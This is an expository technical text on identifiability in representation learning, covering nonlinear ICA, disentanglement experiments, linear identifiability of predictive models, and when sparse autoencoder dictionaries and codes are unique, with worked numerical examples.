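Relabelling ensures that "component 1" refers to the same component in every draw, but it doesn't establish what that component represents. In 1948, the statistician C. R. Rao published the heights of 454 plants of two types, and a histogram of them shows little sign of two groups. When Jasra and colleagues fitted two Gaussians to the heights, the labels switched throughout the run, and both components had an average height of 13.82 cm before relabelling. After relabelling with Stephens's algorithm, component 1 had a mean of 13.75 cm and 80% of the weight, and component 2 had a mean of 13.90 cm and 20%. Rao, by contrast, had estimated the mixing proportion at 0.566.

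Jasra and colleagues added a little random noise to undo the rounding in Rao's table, so the two analyses may not agree exactly. They concluded that the relabelling had worked well and had shown that one component was enough to explain the data. The labels were consistent across all 10,000 draws, but nobody had checked which plants were in each component, so there was no reason to name either one after a type of plant.

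## Nonlinear latent variables: what information must be added

A mixture model assigns each input to one cluster, but most inputs vary in several ways at once. Pictures of a toy car, for example, can differ in the car's size, position, colour and angle. It would be convenient if a network kept a separate number for each of these factors, because each number could then be named. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one factor while the others stay fixed changes only one coordinate of the representation.

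Linear ICA recovers independent non-Gaussian sources, up to order, sign and scale, if the data are linear mixtures of them. Pictures are not linear mixtures of their factors. For example, as a dark car moves steadily across a picture, a pixel in its path darkens and then brightens again. Nonlinear ICA therefore assumes only that the data x equal f(s), where the sources s are independent and f is smooth and invertible. These assumptions are too weak to determine the sources.

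### How to scramble independent factors

The mathematician Georges Darmois found the basic difficulty in 1952, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. To illustrate it with the two school tests, we can keep each student's reading score and replace the arithmetic score with the student's percentile in arithmetic among students with the same reading score. Students who score 1.6 in reading average 1.28 in arithmetic, with a standard deviation of 0.54, so a student with 1.6 in reading and 0.8 in arithmetic is at the 19th percentile. At every reading score, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The percentile is therefore independent of the reading score, even though the reading and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.8.

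The reading score and the percentile together determine both original scores, so they qualify as independent sources. By this standard, "reading score" would be as good a name for a source as "verbal ability". Starting with arithmetic gives another solution, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out, and so does starting with any smooth combination of the two scores. With more variables, one replaces each in turn by its percentile given all the earlier ones, a procedure that *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

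Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version that bears directly on disentanglement. Suppose a method has found the true factors, and that these are independent. There are then infinitely many rival sets of factors that have exactly the same distribution, and in each of them every rival factor depends on every true one. One can construct a rival set in four steps:

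1. Replace each factor with its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each uniform value with the standard Gaussian value that has the same cumulative probability.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. Independent standard Gaussians remain independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Take two factors, size and position, that are already uniform between 0 and 1, so that step 1 changes nothing. For the rotation, use the sum and the difference, each divided by √2. Two pictures that differ only in position then come out as follows:

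| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Size, position | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Gaussian values | 1.28, 0 | 1.28, 1.28 |
| After the rotation | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.81, 0 |
| Rival factors | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.97, 0.50 |

Only the position has changed, but both rival factors are different. A generator that takes the rival factors as input can unscramble them and then draw the same picture as before. It produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no collection of pictures can be evidence for one set of factors over the other.

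Linear ICA can recover the axes from the square cloud that uniform sources form. Step 2 bends that square into a round cloud, step 3 rotates the cloud, and step 4 bends it back into a square. Non-Gaussian sources are therefore no longer enough to determine the axes when the mixing can be nonlinear.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the leading methods of the time. All were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an input into a few random numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. Each variant changed the training objective in a way meant to separate the factors. The researchers trained six variants at six strengths with 50 seeds each, on seven datasets of simple images such as drawn shapes and model cars, for a total of more than 12,000 models. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could measure how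 well each model had disentangled them, using six different scores.

The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. The variant and its strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the seed. A run with a good seed and a badly chosen strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a well-chosen strength.

Someone who runs such a method on new data has no true factors to compare with, so they must choose among runs in some other way. Reconstruction error and other label-free quantities did not consistently predict the disentanglement scores. The researchers then took the variant and strength that had scored best in one setting and used them in another. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, this choice did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 81% of trials. The figure fell to 59% on a different dataset, and to 55% when both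 the dataset and the score were different. Because ties counted as successes, 55% is hardly better than guessing. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), stresses that the choice is not clear-cut even with labels, since different scores do not always identify the same models as disentangled.

Defenders of these methods can reply that architecture and training bias models toward some solutions. For example, a network may learn size alone more easily than a complicated combination of size and position. Locatello and colleagues accept this point. Their theorem rules out disentanglement only when such biases are absent, and they add that the biases must also suit the data.

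The experiment is a partial test of this reply. Every model used the same optimiser and the same convolutional architecture, of a kind standard for images. If those had been enough to single out the true factors, results from different seeds should have agreed much better than they did. Another architecture might still succeed, but, as with PCA, agreement between runs would not show that the factors were the right ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that VAEs in their usual form assume Gaussian latent variables, which adds the rotation problem from factor analysis to the nonlinear one.

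### Information that narrows the choice

A rival solution in Squires and Ravikumar's framework needs both an admissible distribution of concepts and an admissible mixing rule. If every invertible mixing rule is admissible, the second requirement excludes no rival solutions. Identifying the concepts therefore requires either more information about their distribution or restrictions on the mixing rule.

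| Added information | Main assumption | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Sources are independent of each other at every time lag, and each depends enough on its own past | Order, and an increasing or decreasing map of each factor |
| Groups or other auxiliary variables | Sources are independent within each group, and their distributions differ enough between groups | Order and a separate map of each factor, which may lose the sign |
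| A second view of the same sources | The two views are sufficiently different, and noise affects each source separately | Order and a separate invertible map of each factor |
| Pairs that differ in one factor | Every factor changes alone in some pairs | Order and a separate invertible map of each factor |
| Interventions | Each one shifts only a few factors, in varied combinations | At least order and scale, and mixing among factors that always shift together |
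| Sparse mixing | Each observed variable depends on few factors | Order, sign and scale, if the mixing is linear |

An auxiliary variable is something observed alongside the data that changes the distribution of the sources. It can make even Gaussian sources identifiable. Suppose that two year groups take the school tests. In the first, verbal ability v and numerical ability n both have variance 1, and in the second, v has variance 4 while n still has variance 1. In the first group, g = (v + n)/√2 and t = (v − n)/√2 are independent, as before. In the second, their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and their correlation is 0.6. Only v and n are independent in both groups, so knowing each student's year group lets us identify them as the sources, which we could not do from the scores alone. If both variances had risen to 4, however, g and t would have stayed independent, and the second group would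 not have ruled them out. This is why the theorems require the auxiliary variable to affect different sources differently.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) extended this idea to nonlinear mixing. The method trains a classifier to tell real pairs of an input and its auxiliary variable from pairs with a random auxiliary variable. To do this, the classifier must learn how the sources vary with the auxiliary variable. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues, 2019) built the same information into a VAE by letting the assumed distribution of its latent variables depend on the auxiliary variable. The paper also proves that VAEs are unidentifiable when their latent distribution does not depend on anything observed.

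The auxiliary variable can be a class label, the time, or the recent past. Language models process text in order, so such a variable is always available for their activations. It is less clear whether the sources meet the other conditions. Honesty and politeness, for example, may be correlated within a single conversation as well as across conversations, in which case they are not independent given the time. The original theorems also assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that they do not indicate how large a sample is enough.

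The function that remains unknown for each factor can affect which name fits it. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that in the simplest models where only the variances change between groups, one can recover only the squares of the sources. If a source ran from blatant lying at −3 to full confession at 3, its square would be 9 at both ends. An analyst who named the recovered feature "honesty" would then mistake the worst lies for the most honest answers.

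A second view, such as the sound that accompanies a video, can also serve as an auxiliary variable. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) treats it this way and models it as a different nonlinear mixture of slightly perturbed sources.

Pairs that differ in one factor work more directly. Pictures A and B differ only in position, but both rival factors change between them, so a method that allows only one coordinate to change per pair would reject the rival factors. With enough such pairs for every factor, each coordinate can depend on only one factor, and the factors don't have to be independent. If size and position always changed together, the pairs could not separate them, and we could name only the two-dimensional block they form. Pairs that differ in only one factor are hard to find in language. Changing "the cat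 sleeps" to "the cats sleep" makes the noun plural but also changes the verb, so a feature that responds to the difference might track either change.

Researchers can't always observe the same item before and after a change. Measuring a single cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so biologists compare populations of cells with and without a genetic perturbation. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) assumes that each perturbation shifts only a few latent variables, without specifying which. Like pairs, this excludes rival factors because a shift in one true factor would show up in several rival ones. In a language model, researchers can easily change the prompt, but they have to assume that changing one property of it shifts few of the network's latent variables.

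Another option is to restrict the mixing by assuming that each test depends on only a few factors. Suppose vocabulary and spelling tests draw only on v, and fractions and geometry tests only on n. The four tests then have four non-zero loadings. Rotating the factors by 45° gives eight, so a preference for few loadings picks out v and n even if both are Gaussian. But this preference misleads if the true mixing is not sparse. The reading and arithmetic tests each draw on both abilities, yet the preference would favour 0.89v + 0.45n as a factor, because reading could then depend on that factor alone, reducing the number of loadings from four to three.

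### Networks trained to predict

Language models and image classifiers learn from a task, which might supply some of the missing information. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that predict an answer y from an input x by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model, f(x) is the vector of M activations just before the final linear layer, and g(y) is a learned vector for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models give the same probabilities, their activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof is short:

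- Call the models (f, g) and (f*, g*). Equal probabilities imply equal ratios of probabilities for any two answers a and b. The sums cancel in these ratios, and taking logarithms leaves (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))ᵀf*(x).
- Write down this equation for M pairs of answers, and put the differences between answer vectors into the columns of matrices L and L*. Then Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x).
- If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = Af*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀ is the same for every input.

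The diversity condition is that the matrices must be invertible, which requires at least M + 1 possible answers. The smallest GPT-2 language model has 768 activations at this layer and about 50,000 possible tokens, which is more than enough. A classifier with ten classes and hundreds of activations fails the condition.

Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate as strongly as possible. The activations at the last layer were much more similar across models than those at three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer and not the middle layers where interpretability researchers often look for features. In experiments on small images, the similarity also rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

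*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the theorem's diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of activations. A linear map then relates only the part of the activations that affects the predictions. The rest can differ in any way, even nonlinearly, so two directions that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in another. Some properties still carry over. For example, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, may be able to tell from a text's activations whether the model would answer "yes" if asked whether the text is in English. If this ability depends only on the part that affects predictions, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do.

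Marconato and colleagues also explain why two real models may never give the same probabilities. A model of this form assigns a nonzero probability to every string of tokens, but many strings never occur in real text, so no such model can match the data exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that approximately equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations, at least if closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

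A small case of this construction has four answers and two activations. In one model, the answer vectors for cat, dog, car and truck point in four directions around a circle, 90° apart, in that order. In the other, the order is cat, car, dog, truck. The answer vectors have length 10, and each image's activation vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the right answer. Both models then assign the right answer a probability of 99.99%. The divergence between them is only about 0.0005, because their predictions differ only in which wrong answer is least likely. But the vectors for cat and car point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

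Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. They defined a stricter distance between models' predictions and proved that closeness in this distance does imply similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to one another by this measure, which agrees with what Roeder and colleagues had seen for larger networks.

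These results concern stability, because they compare one trained model with another. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about recovering the true latent variables. It assumes that each class has a centre on a sphere, that the latent vectors of its members follow a bell-shaped distribution around that centre, and that the input is an invertible function of the latent vector. If there are enough well-spread classes and a classifier reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual training loss, then its activations are a linear function of the true latent variables. The labels need not be meaningful, since a variant that gives every training example its own label also recovers the latent variables up to a linear map.

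In simulations that met the assumptions, linear regression on the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables when there were five, 97% when there were ten, and 82% when there were twenty. With five latent variables packed tightly around the class centres, it explained 66%. The theorem describes the best possible classifier, and trained classifiers can evidently fall well short of it even on simple problems.

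Reizinger and colleagues trained networks only to recognise categories in image datasets with known factors, then predicted other factors from the activations. In one set of drawn scenes, predictions of an object's size correlated with the true size at 0.21 when made from raw pixels and 0.99 when made from a convolutional network. Convolutional networks did better than plain ones in most of these tests, which supports the view that architecture matters, though only for recovery up to a linear map. On ImageNet photographs, linear classifiers could predict most of the properties that human annotators had marked, but this evidence is weaker because those properties are unlikely to be the true latent variables.

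### What a linear map leaves open

If a model's activations are known only up to a linear map, single directions cannot be named. Suppose one model's activations have two coordinates, honesty h and politeness p. A second model with coordinates h + p and p can make exactly the same predictions. Its first coordinate is 1 for both a blunt truth (h = 1, p = 0) and a polite lie (h = −1, p = 2). An analyst who found this coordinate without labels and looked at the inputs on which it was strongest would see a mixture of honesty and politeness. Angles between directions do not identify the features either, because raising honesty alone and raising politeness alone move the activations at right angles in the first model but at 45° to each other in the second.

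A linear probe trained on answers labelled honest or dishonest can recover h in both models; in the second, it does so by subtracting p from h + p. Recovery up to a linear map is therefore enough to find a concept chosen in advance, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another if no concepts have been specified.

Klindt and colleagues therefore treat it as a first step, which turns the nonlinear problem into a linear one. They propose then separating the concepts by sparse coding, assuming that only a few are present in any one input. Sparse coding is also meant to handle networks that represent more concepts than they have activations. In those networks, even a known linear map has no inverse that would recover the concepts.

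In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how far this second step succeeds in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that let them control four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the models' activations. Simple probes could predict the concepts very well from all the features together, and most features responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and predictions kept improving noticeably until the probes had at least ten. They conclude that the SAEs recovered the concepts up to a linear map but not up to order and sign. A feature named "past tense" might respond only to the past tense, but several other features could fit the name equally well.

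Mueller and colleagues also varied how strongly pairs of concepts were correlated in the training sentences. Most methods, including probes trained with concept labels, got worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of activations, had the best main correlation score among the methods without concept labels. Supervised probes did much better than the SAEs, and Mueller and colleagues recommend the probes to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

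## Dictionary features: checking whether the sparse description is unique

Sparse coding is meant to determine the axes that a linear map leaves undetermined. If each activation vector is a sum of only a few atoms, a dictionary whose atoms are mixtures of those atoms should need more terms to describe the same vectors, so a limit on the number of terms would rule it out. Naming an SAE atom "plural nouns" makes a claim about a direction in the network and about the inputs on which that direction is active. The claim therefore needs two separate conditions to hold. The activations must allow only one dictionary, and each activation vector must have only one sparse code when the dictionary is known.

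### One dictionary, several codes

Take a dictionary of four atoms in the plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If a code may use two atoms, every pair can rebuild the vector (2, 1) exactly:

| Atoms | Coefficients | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 3.00 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 1 and 1.41 | 2.41 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 | −1 and 2.83 | 3.83 |
| (1, 0) and (1, −1)/√2 | 3 and −1.41 | 4.41 |
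| (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2 | 3 and 2.83 | 5.83 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 2.12 and 0.71 | 2.83 |

The first and last rows repeat the disagreement between the two analysts of the school tests. Even though the dictionary here contains all four directions, it doesn't determine which two are present. Most SAEs forbid negative coefficients, which leaves four of the six codes. Some also penalise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (an L1 penalty), which would select the second row, but that choice is a convention, as in PCA.

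If a code may use only one atom, the ambiguity disappears. The vector (3, 0) is 3 × (1, 0), and no other single atom can produce it.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. In the plane example it is 3, because no two atoms are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. Codes with at most k atoms are unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two such codes z and z′ rebuild the same vector, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, a spark above 2k forces z and z′ to be equal. Conversely, if 2k or fewer atoms are dependent, dividing them into two groups of at most k gives two codes for one vector. In the plane example, (1, 0) + (0, 1) equals √2 times the third atom, so only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique.

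This condition is easy to meet when there are many dimensions. Any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most N + 1. A dictionary of randomly drawn atoms reaches that maximum with probability 1, so in 768 dimensions its codes of up to 384 atoms would be unique. But Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark of a particular trained dictionary is NP-hard.

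A large spark also doesn't guarantee a unique sparse description when small errors are allowed. Suppose two atoms of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.995. They are linearly independent, but their tips are only 0.1 apart, and the point halfway between them lies 0.05 from each. An SAE that allows an error of 0.05 could describe that point by either atom.

Mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between any two atoms, is easy to compute. Codes of k atoms are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. (Wang and colleagues give the looser condition μ(k − 1) < 1, but the plane example, with μ = 0.71 and k = 2, meets it and has six codes.) The first condition is too strict for many SAEs. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is always at least 0.033, so coherence can't certify codes of more than 15 atoms, and SAEs often use more.

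The restricted isometry property (RIP) deals with errors directly. A dictionary has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. In words, rebuilding a vector from its code roughly preserves length. Suppose this holds with δ < 1 for all codes of up to 2k atoms, and two k-atom codes both rebuild x with an error of at most ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, so the codes themselves differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For the two nearly parallel atoms, δ is 0.995 and ε is 0.05, which allows a difference of 1.41. That is exactly the distance between "one unit of the first atom" and "one unit of the second". To verify the property for k = 40 and 4,096 atoms, one would have to check more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms.

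### When the dictionary must be learned too

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition can also make the dictionary unique. Suppose a dictionary of K atoms has a spark greater than 2k. There are then

k · C(K, k)²

sparse codes, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of K, such that the vectors built from them have only one description with k atoms each. Any rival dictionary of K atoms that rebuilds all these vectors exactly, with codes as sparse, must be the original one with its atoms reordered and rescaled (perhaps by a negative number). The rival doesn't have to meet the spark condition itself.

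For k = 1 the proof is short. If the data include each of the K atoms once, on its own, a rival dictionary must represent each with a single atom, so it needs an atom parallel to each original. One rival atom can't be parallel to two originals, because those would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids.

For larger k, each choice of k atoms spans a k-dimensional subspace, and the examples include k · C(K, k) vectors from every such subspace. The rival dictionary has only C(K, k) sets of k atoms, so at least k of those vectors must be coded with the same set. These k vectors span the subspace, so the rival's set spans it too. Once the two dictionaries agree on every subspace, a combinatorial argument shows that they also agree on the individual atoms, which lie where the subspaces intersect.

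With 16 atoms and k = 3, there are 560 possible triples. The theorem requires 1,680 examples of each, or 940,800 in total. Hillar and Sommer also show that if the coefficients are random, k + 1 examples of each triple, or 2,240 in total, are enough with probability 1. If the triples are also chosen at random, 224,000 examples are enough with a probability of at least 99%.

For an SAE with 100,000 atoms, the first formula gives about 8 × 10²⁸ examples even at k = 3, and the smaller one gives about 7 × 10¹⁴. No one has that much text, so nobody can cite this theorem as a guarantee that an SAE's dictionary is unique. But the large bounds aren't evidence that the dictionary is ambiguous, because far fewer examples may be enough. For k = 1, the general formula gives K² examples, although the proof above used only K, so with 100,000 atoms it overstates the number needed by a factor of 100,000.

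The theorem requires every combination of k atoms to occur. Few documents combine Hebrew script, base64 code and the Golden Gate Bridge, and most combinations of 40 concepts never occur, so more data would not remove the difficulty.

Squires and Ravikumar show that with unlimited data, a spark above 2k makes the dictionary and codes identifiable up to order and scale. They note that the usual SAE model lacks this guarantee because it sets no lower limit on the spark, but that one can check a dictionary after training. Wang and colleagues mention a result by Song and colleagues that seems to supply the missing limit. If a TopK SAE can decode every k-atom code and encode the result back to the same code, its spark must exceed 2k, because an encoder can't return two different codes for one vector. However, the result assumes zero reconstruction error, which SAEs trained on real activations don't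 achieve. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) covers noisy signals.

### Checking only the codes that occur

Nelson and colleagues adapted this theory to SAEs. They define identifiability by comparing two SAEs with k-atom codes, trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. The model is nearly identifiable if reordering the atoms, and flipping signs where needed, brings the two dictionaries within ε_D of each other and the two codes within ε_z for almost every input. If the codes are bounded, some ε_D and ε_z always satisfy this condition, so the definition is informative only when both are small. It tests whether the learned description is stable, without reference to true concepts.

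They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes by constructing a dictionary from k atoms at right angles and two further atoms in the plane of the last two, much like the four atoms in the plane above. For any continuous encoder used with this dictionary, another one produces the same reconstructions from different active atoms. In the plane example, one encoder could always use (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise concludes that a correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction don't guarantee correct codes.

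The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs tend to learn them. In the construction, all atoms lie in a k-dimensional space, so any k independent atoms can reconstruct any vector in it. A trained dictionary spans many more dimensions. Still, comparing atoms between runs can't replace comparing codes.

To get a positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. They draw two inputs, combine the sets of atoms active on each, and require approximate preservation of length only for the combined sets that can arise this way. This approximate RIP ignores combinations that never occur, so any guarantee based on it holds only for the distribution of inputs that the SAE was trained on. Two further assumptions concern the codes:

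- **Richness.** For every atom, some two inputs share that atom and no other. For every pair of atoms, some two inputs with no active atoms in common contain one atom each. If a "plural noun" atom and a "plural verb" atom were always active together, the data would determine only the plane that they span.
- **Diversity.** The coefficients of the active atoms vary independently enough to fill a region of k dimensions. If one coefficient were always twice another, a single atom could replace the two.

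Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen the diversity assumption after their paper was accepted. While formalising the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original assumption was too weak. The proof requires k varied inputs that use the same atoms in the first SAE and also share a set of active atoms in the second, but the original assumption guaranteed only the first condition.

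Under these conditions, two SAEs with a small enough reconstruction error nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes, and the disagreement vanishes as the error goes to zero. The argument follows Hillar and Sommer's but allows some error at each step. Approximate RIP keeps the subspaces spanned by different sets of atoms apart. Low error then forces each subspace of the first SAE to lie close to one of the second. When two subspaces of the first SAE share a single atom, the corresponding subspaces of the second also share a single atom, so the atoms can be matched one by one.

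For k = 40 and activation vectors of length 1, the formal theorem's conditions can hold only if the error stays below roughly 0.01 on every input. On real activations, the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.24, which correspond to typical errors of 0.4 to 0.5. So the theorem doesn't cover these SAEs, though it does give reasons to want low error and well-separated atoms.

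It is also unclear whether their dictionaries satisfy approximate RIP. The researchers measure it for a set S of atoms by the average

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms. Atoms at right angles give 0, and two atoms with cosine similarity c give c². But RIP limits the worst eigenvalue, and an average can hide it. If 78 atoms are at right angles to everything else and the remaining two have a similarity of 0.995, R is only 0.025, even though δ is 0.995. For sets of 80 atoms, R would have to be below about 0.0125 to rule out a zero eigenvalue, which means a linearly dependent set. The lowest value on real activations was 0.114.

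### A more stable autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues modified the standard TopK SAE to make what they call an identifiable SAE (iSAE). Their changes include replacing TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the k coefficients largest in absolute value, so the dictionary no longer needs two opposite atoms for "honesty" and "dishonesty". They also added R to the training objective. For each input, they compute R over the 2k atoms with the largest coefficients before the cut, because these atoms are the most likely to interfere with one another.

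The third step replaces the encoder. A standard encoder scores all atoms at once, so an atom can score highly just because it resembles another that is present. For example, with the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the vector (2, 0, 1) is twice the first atom plus the third. If the encoder's matrix holds the atoms, the scores are 2, 1.6 and 1, so with k = 2 the encoder keeps the first two atoms and drops the third. A second pass could subtract the first atom's contribution of 0.8 × 2 from the second atom's score, leaving 0, and the third atom would take its place. With three atoms in three dimensions, a better matrix would also solve the problem, but when there are more atoms than dimensions, no single matrix gives the right coefficients for every pair. The multistep version (iSAE-ME) makes five passes and learns how much to subtract.

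The researchers trained each version with several seeds on synthetic data built from 4,096 known atoms in 768 dimensions. They also used activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, with the same number of atoms and dimensions and k = 40. In the table below, "similarity" is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms of two runs, and "overlap" is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

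| | Synthetic: similarity | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: overlap | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly stable when atoms are drawn randomly, but its overlap was 0.87 when they were drawn in clusters and so resembled each other more. On Pythia, the whole gain came from allowing negative coefficients, which raised the number of shared active atoms from about 23 to 31 out of 40. Adding the penalty undid part of this gain. The multistep encoder had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap, below that of the standard SAE, so better reconstruction did not bring more agreement.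 Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

They also discarded the encoders and recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that adds one atom at a time and refits the coefficients. For AbsTopK dictionaries on the synthetic data, this raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91, so the dictionaries were good and the encoder was the weak part. On Pythia it lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.40. If the dictionaries determined the codes there, a different method should have found them too. The two encoders may agree partly because they share an architecture. The penalty raised the overlap for matching pursuit to 0.47, which suggests that it improved the dictionaries even though the encoders' overlap on Pythia did not improve.

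More stable SAEs were not clearly more useful. In SAEBench, a set of practical tests, classifiers that used the features to detect given concepts had accuracies of 0.906 to 0.909 for all four versions. The standard SAE was best at removing a misleading concept from a classifier, scoring 0.38 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

### Concepts that almost never meet

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, asked when an SAE recovers true concepts, and not merely the same ones each time. In their model, activations are a linear mixture of n non-negative concepts, each absent with probability S, independently of the others. The SAE uses one matrix for both encoding and decoding. They give three conditions, which they call necessary and sufficient:

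- The concepts are extremely sparse, which means that S approaches 1.
- The SAE has a sparse activation function, such as TopK or ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero).
- The SAE has at least as many atoms as there are concepts.

Sufficiency is easy to understand. As S approaches 1, almost every input that contains any concept contains exactly one, so its activation vector points along that concept's direction. This is the case k = 1, in which the plane example was unambiguous too. (With ReLU, the proof also needs concept directions that never have a positive inner product. TopK with a suitable k doesn't.)

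The first condition is much stronger than ordinary sparsity. With 200 concepts, each absent 99% of the time, only 31% of the non-empty inputs contain a single concept. For that share to reach 99%, each concept has to be absent 99.99% of the time. Sentences in ordinary text contain several concepts at once, such as a language, a tense, a topic and a tone.

The claim of necessity rests on counterexamples, and the one for sparsity contains an error. It has three concepts with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). When the first two are present, the SAE gives (1, 1, −1) before ReLU and (1, 1, 0) after it, which is correct, although Cui and colleagues report a failure. The SAE fails when all three are present, because the second and third cancel. The example therefore shows only that recovery can fail with denser concepts. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers data in which every example contains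 three atoms, so extreme sparsity isn't necessary for uniqueness in general, though an encoder this simple may require it. The paper's revised version, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, puts more emphasis on the negative result that SAEs generally do not fully recover the true concepts unless these are extremely sparse.

### The geometry that each encoder presupposes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that choosing an encoder means assuming something about how concepts are arranged. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, that is, on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of atoms with the highest values are active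 for each input, so each atom is active within a range of angles, and every concept gets the same number of active atoms.

Suppose three groups of inputs lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. No single threshold isolates the middle group, since a feature active at 2 is also active at 3. TopK can't isolate it either, because all three groups lie at the same angle.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in the plane, some close to the origin and some far from it. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on all of a cluster and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on clusters that a straight line could separate from the rest, but none scored above 0.5 on a cluster that it couldn't. In a second test, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's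 variance only if k exceeded its number of directions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more atoms for clusters that varied in more directions.

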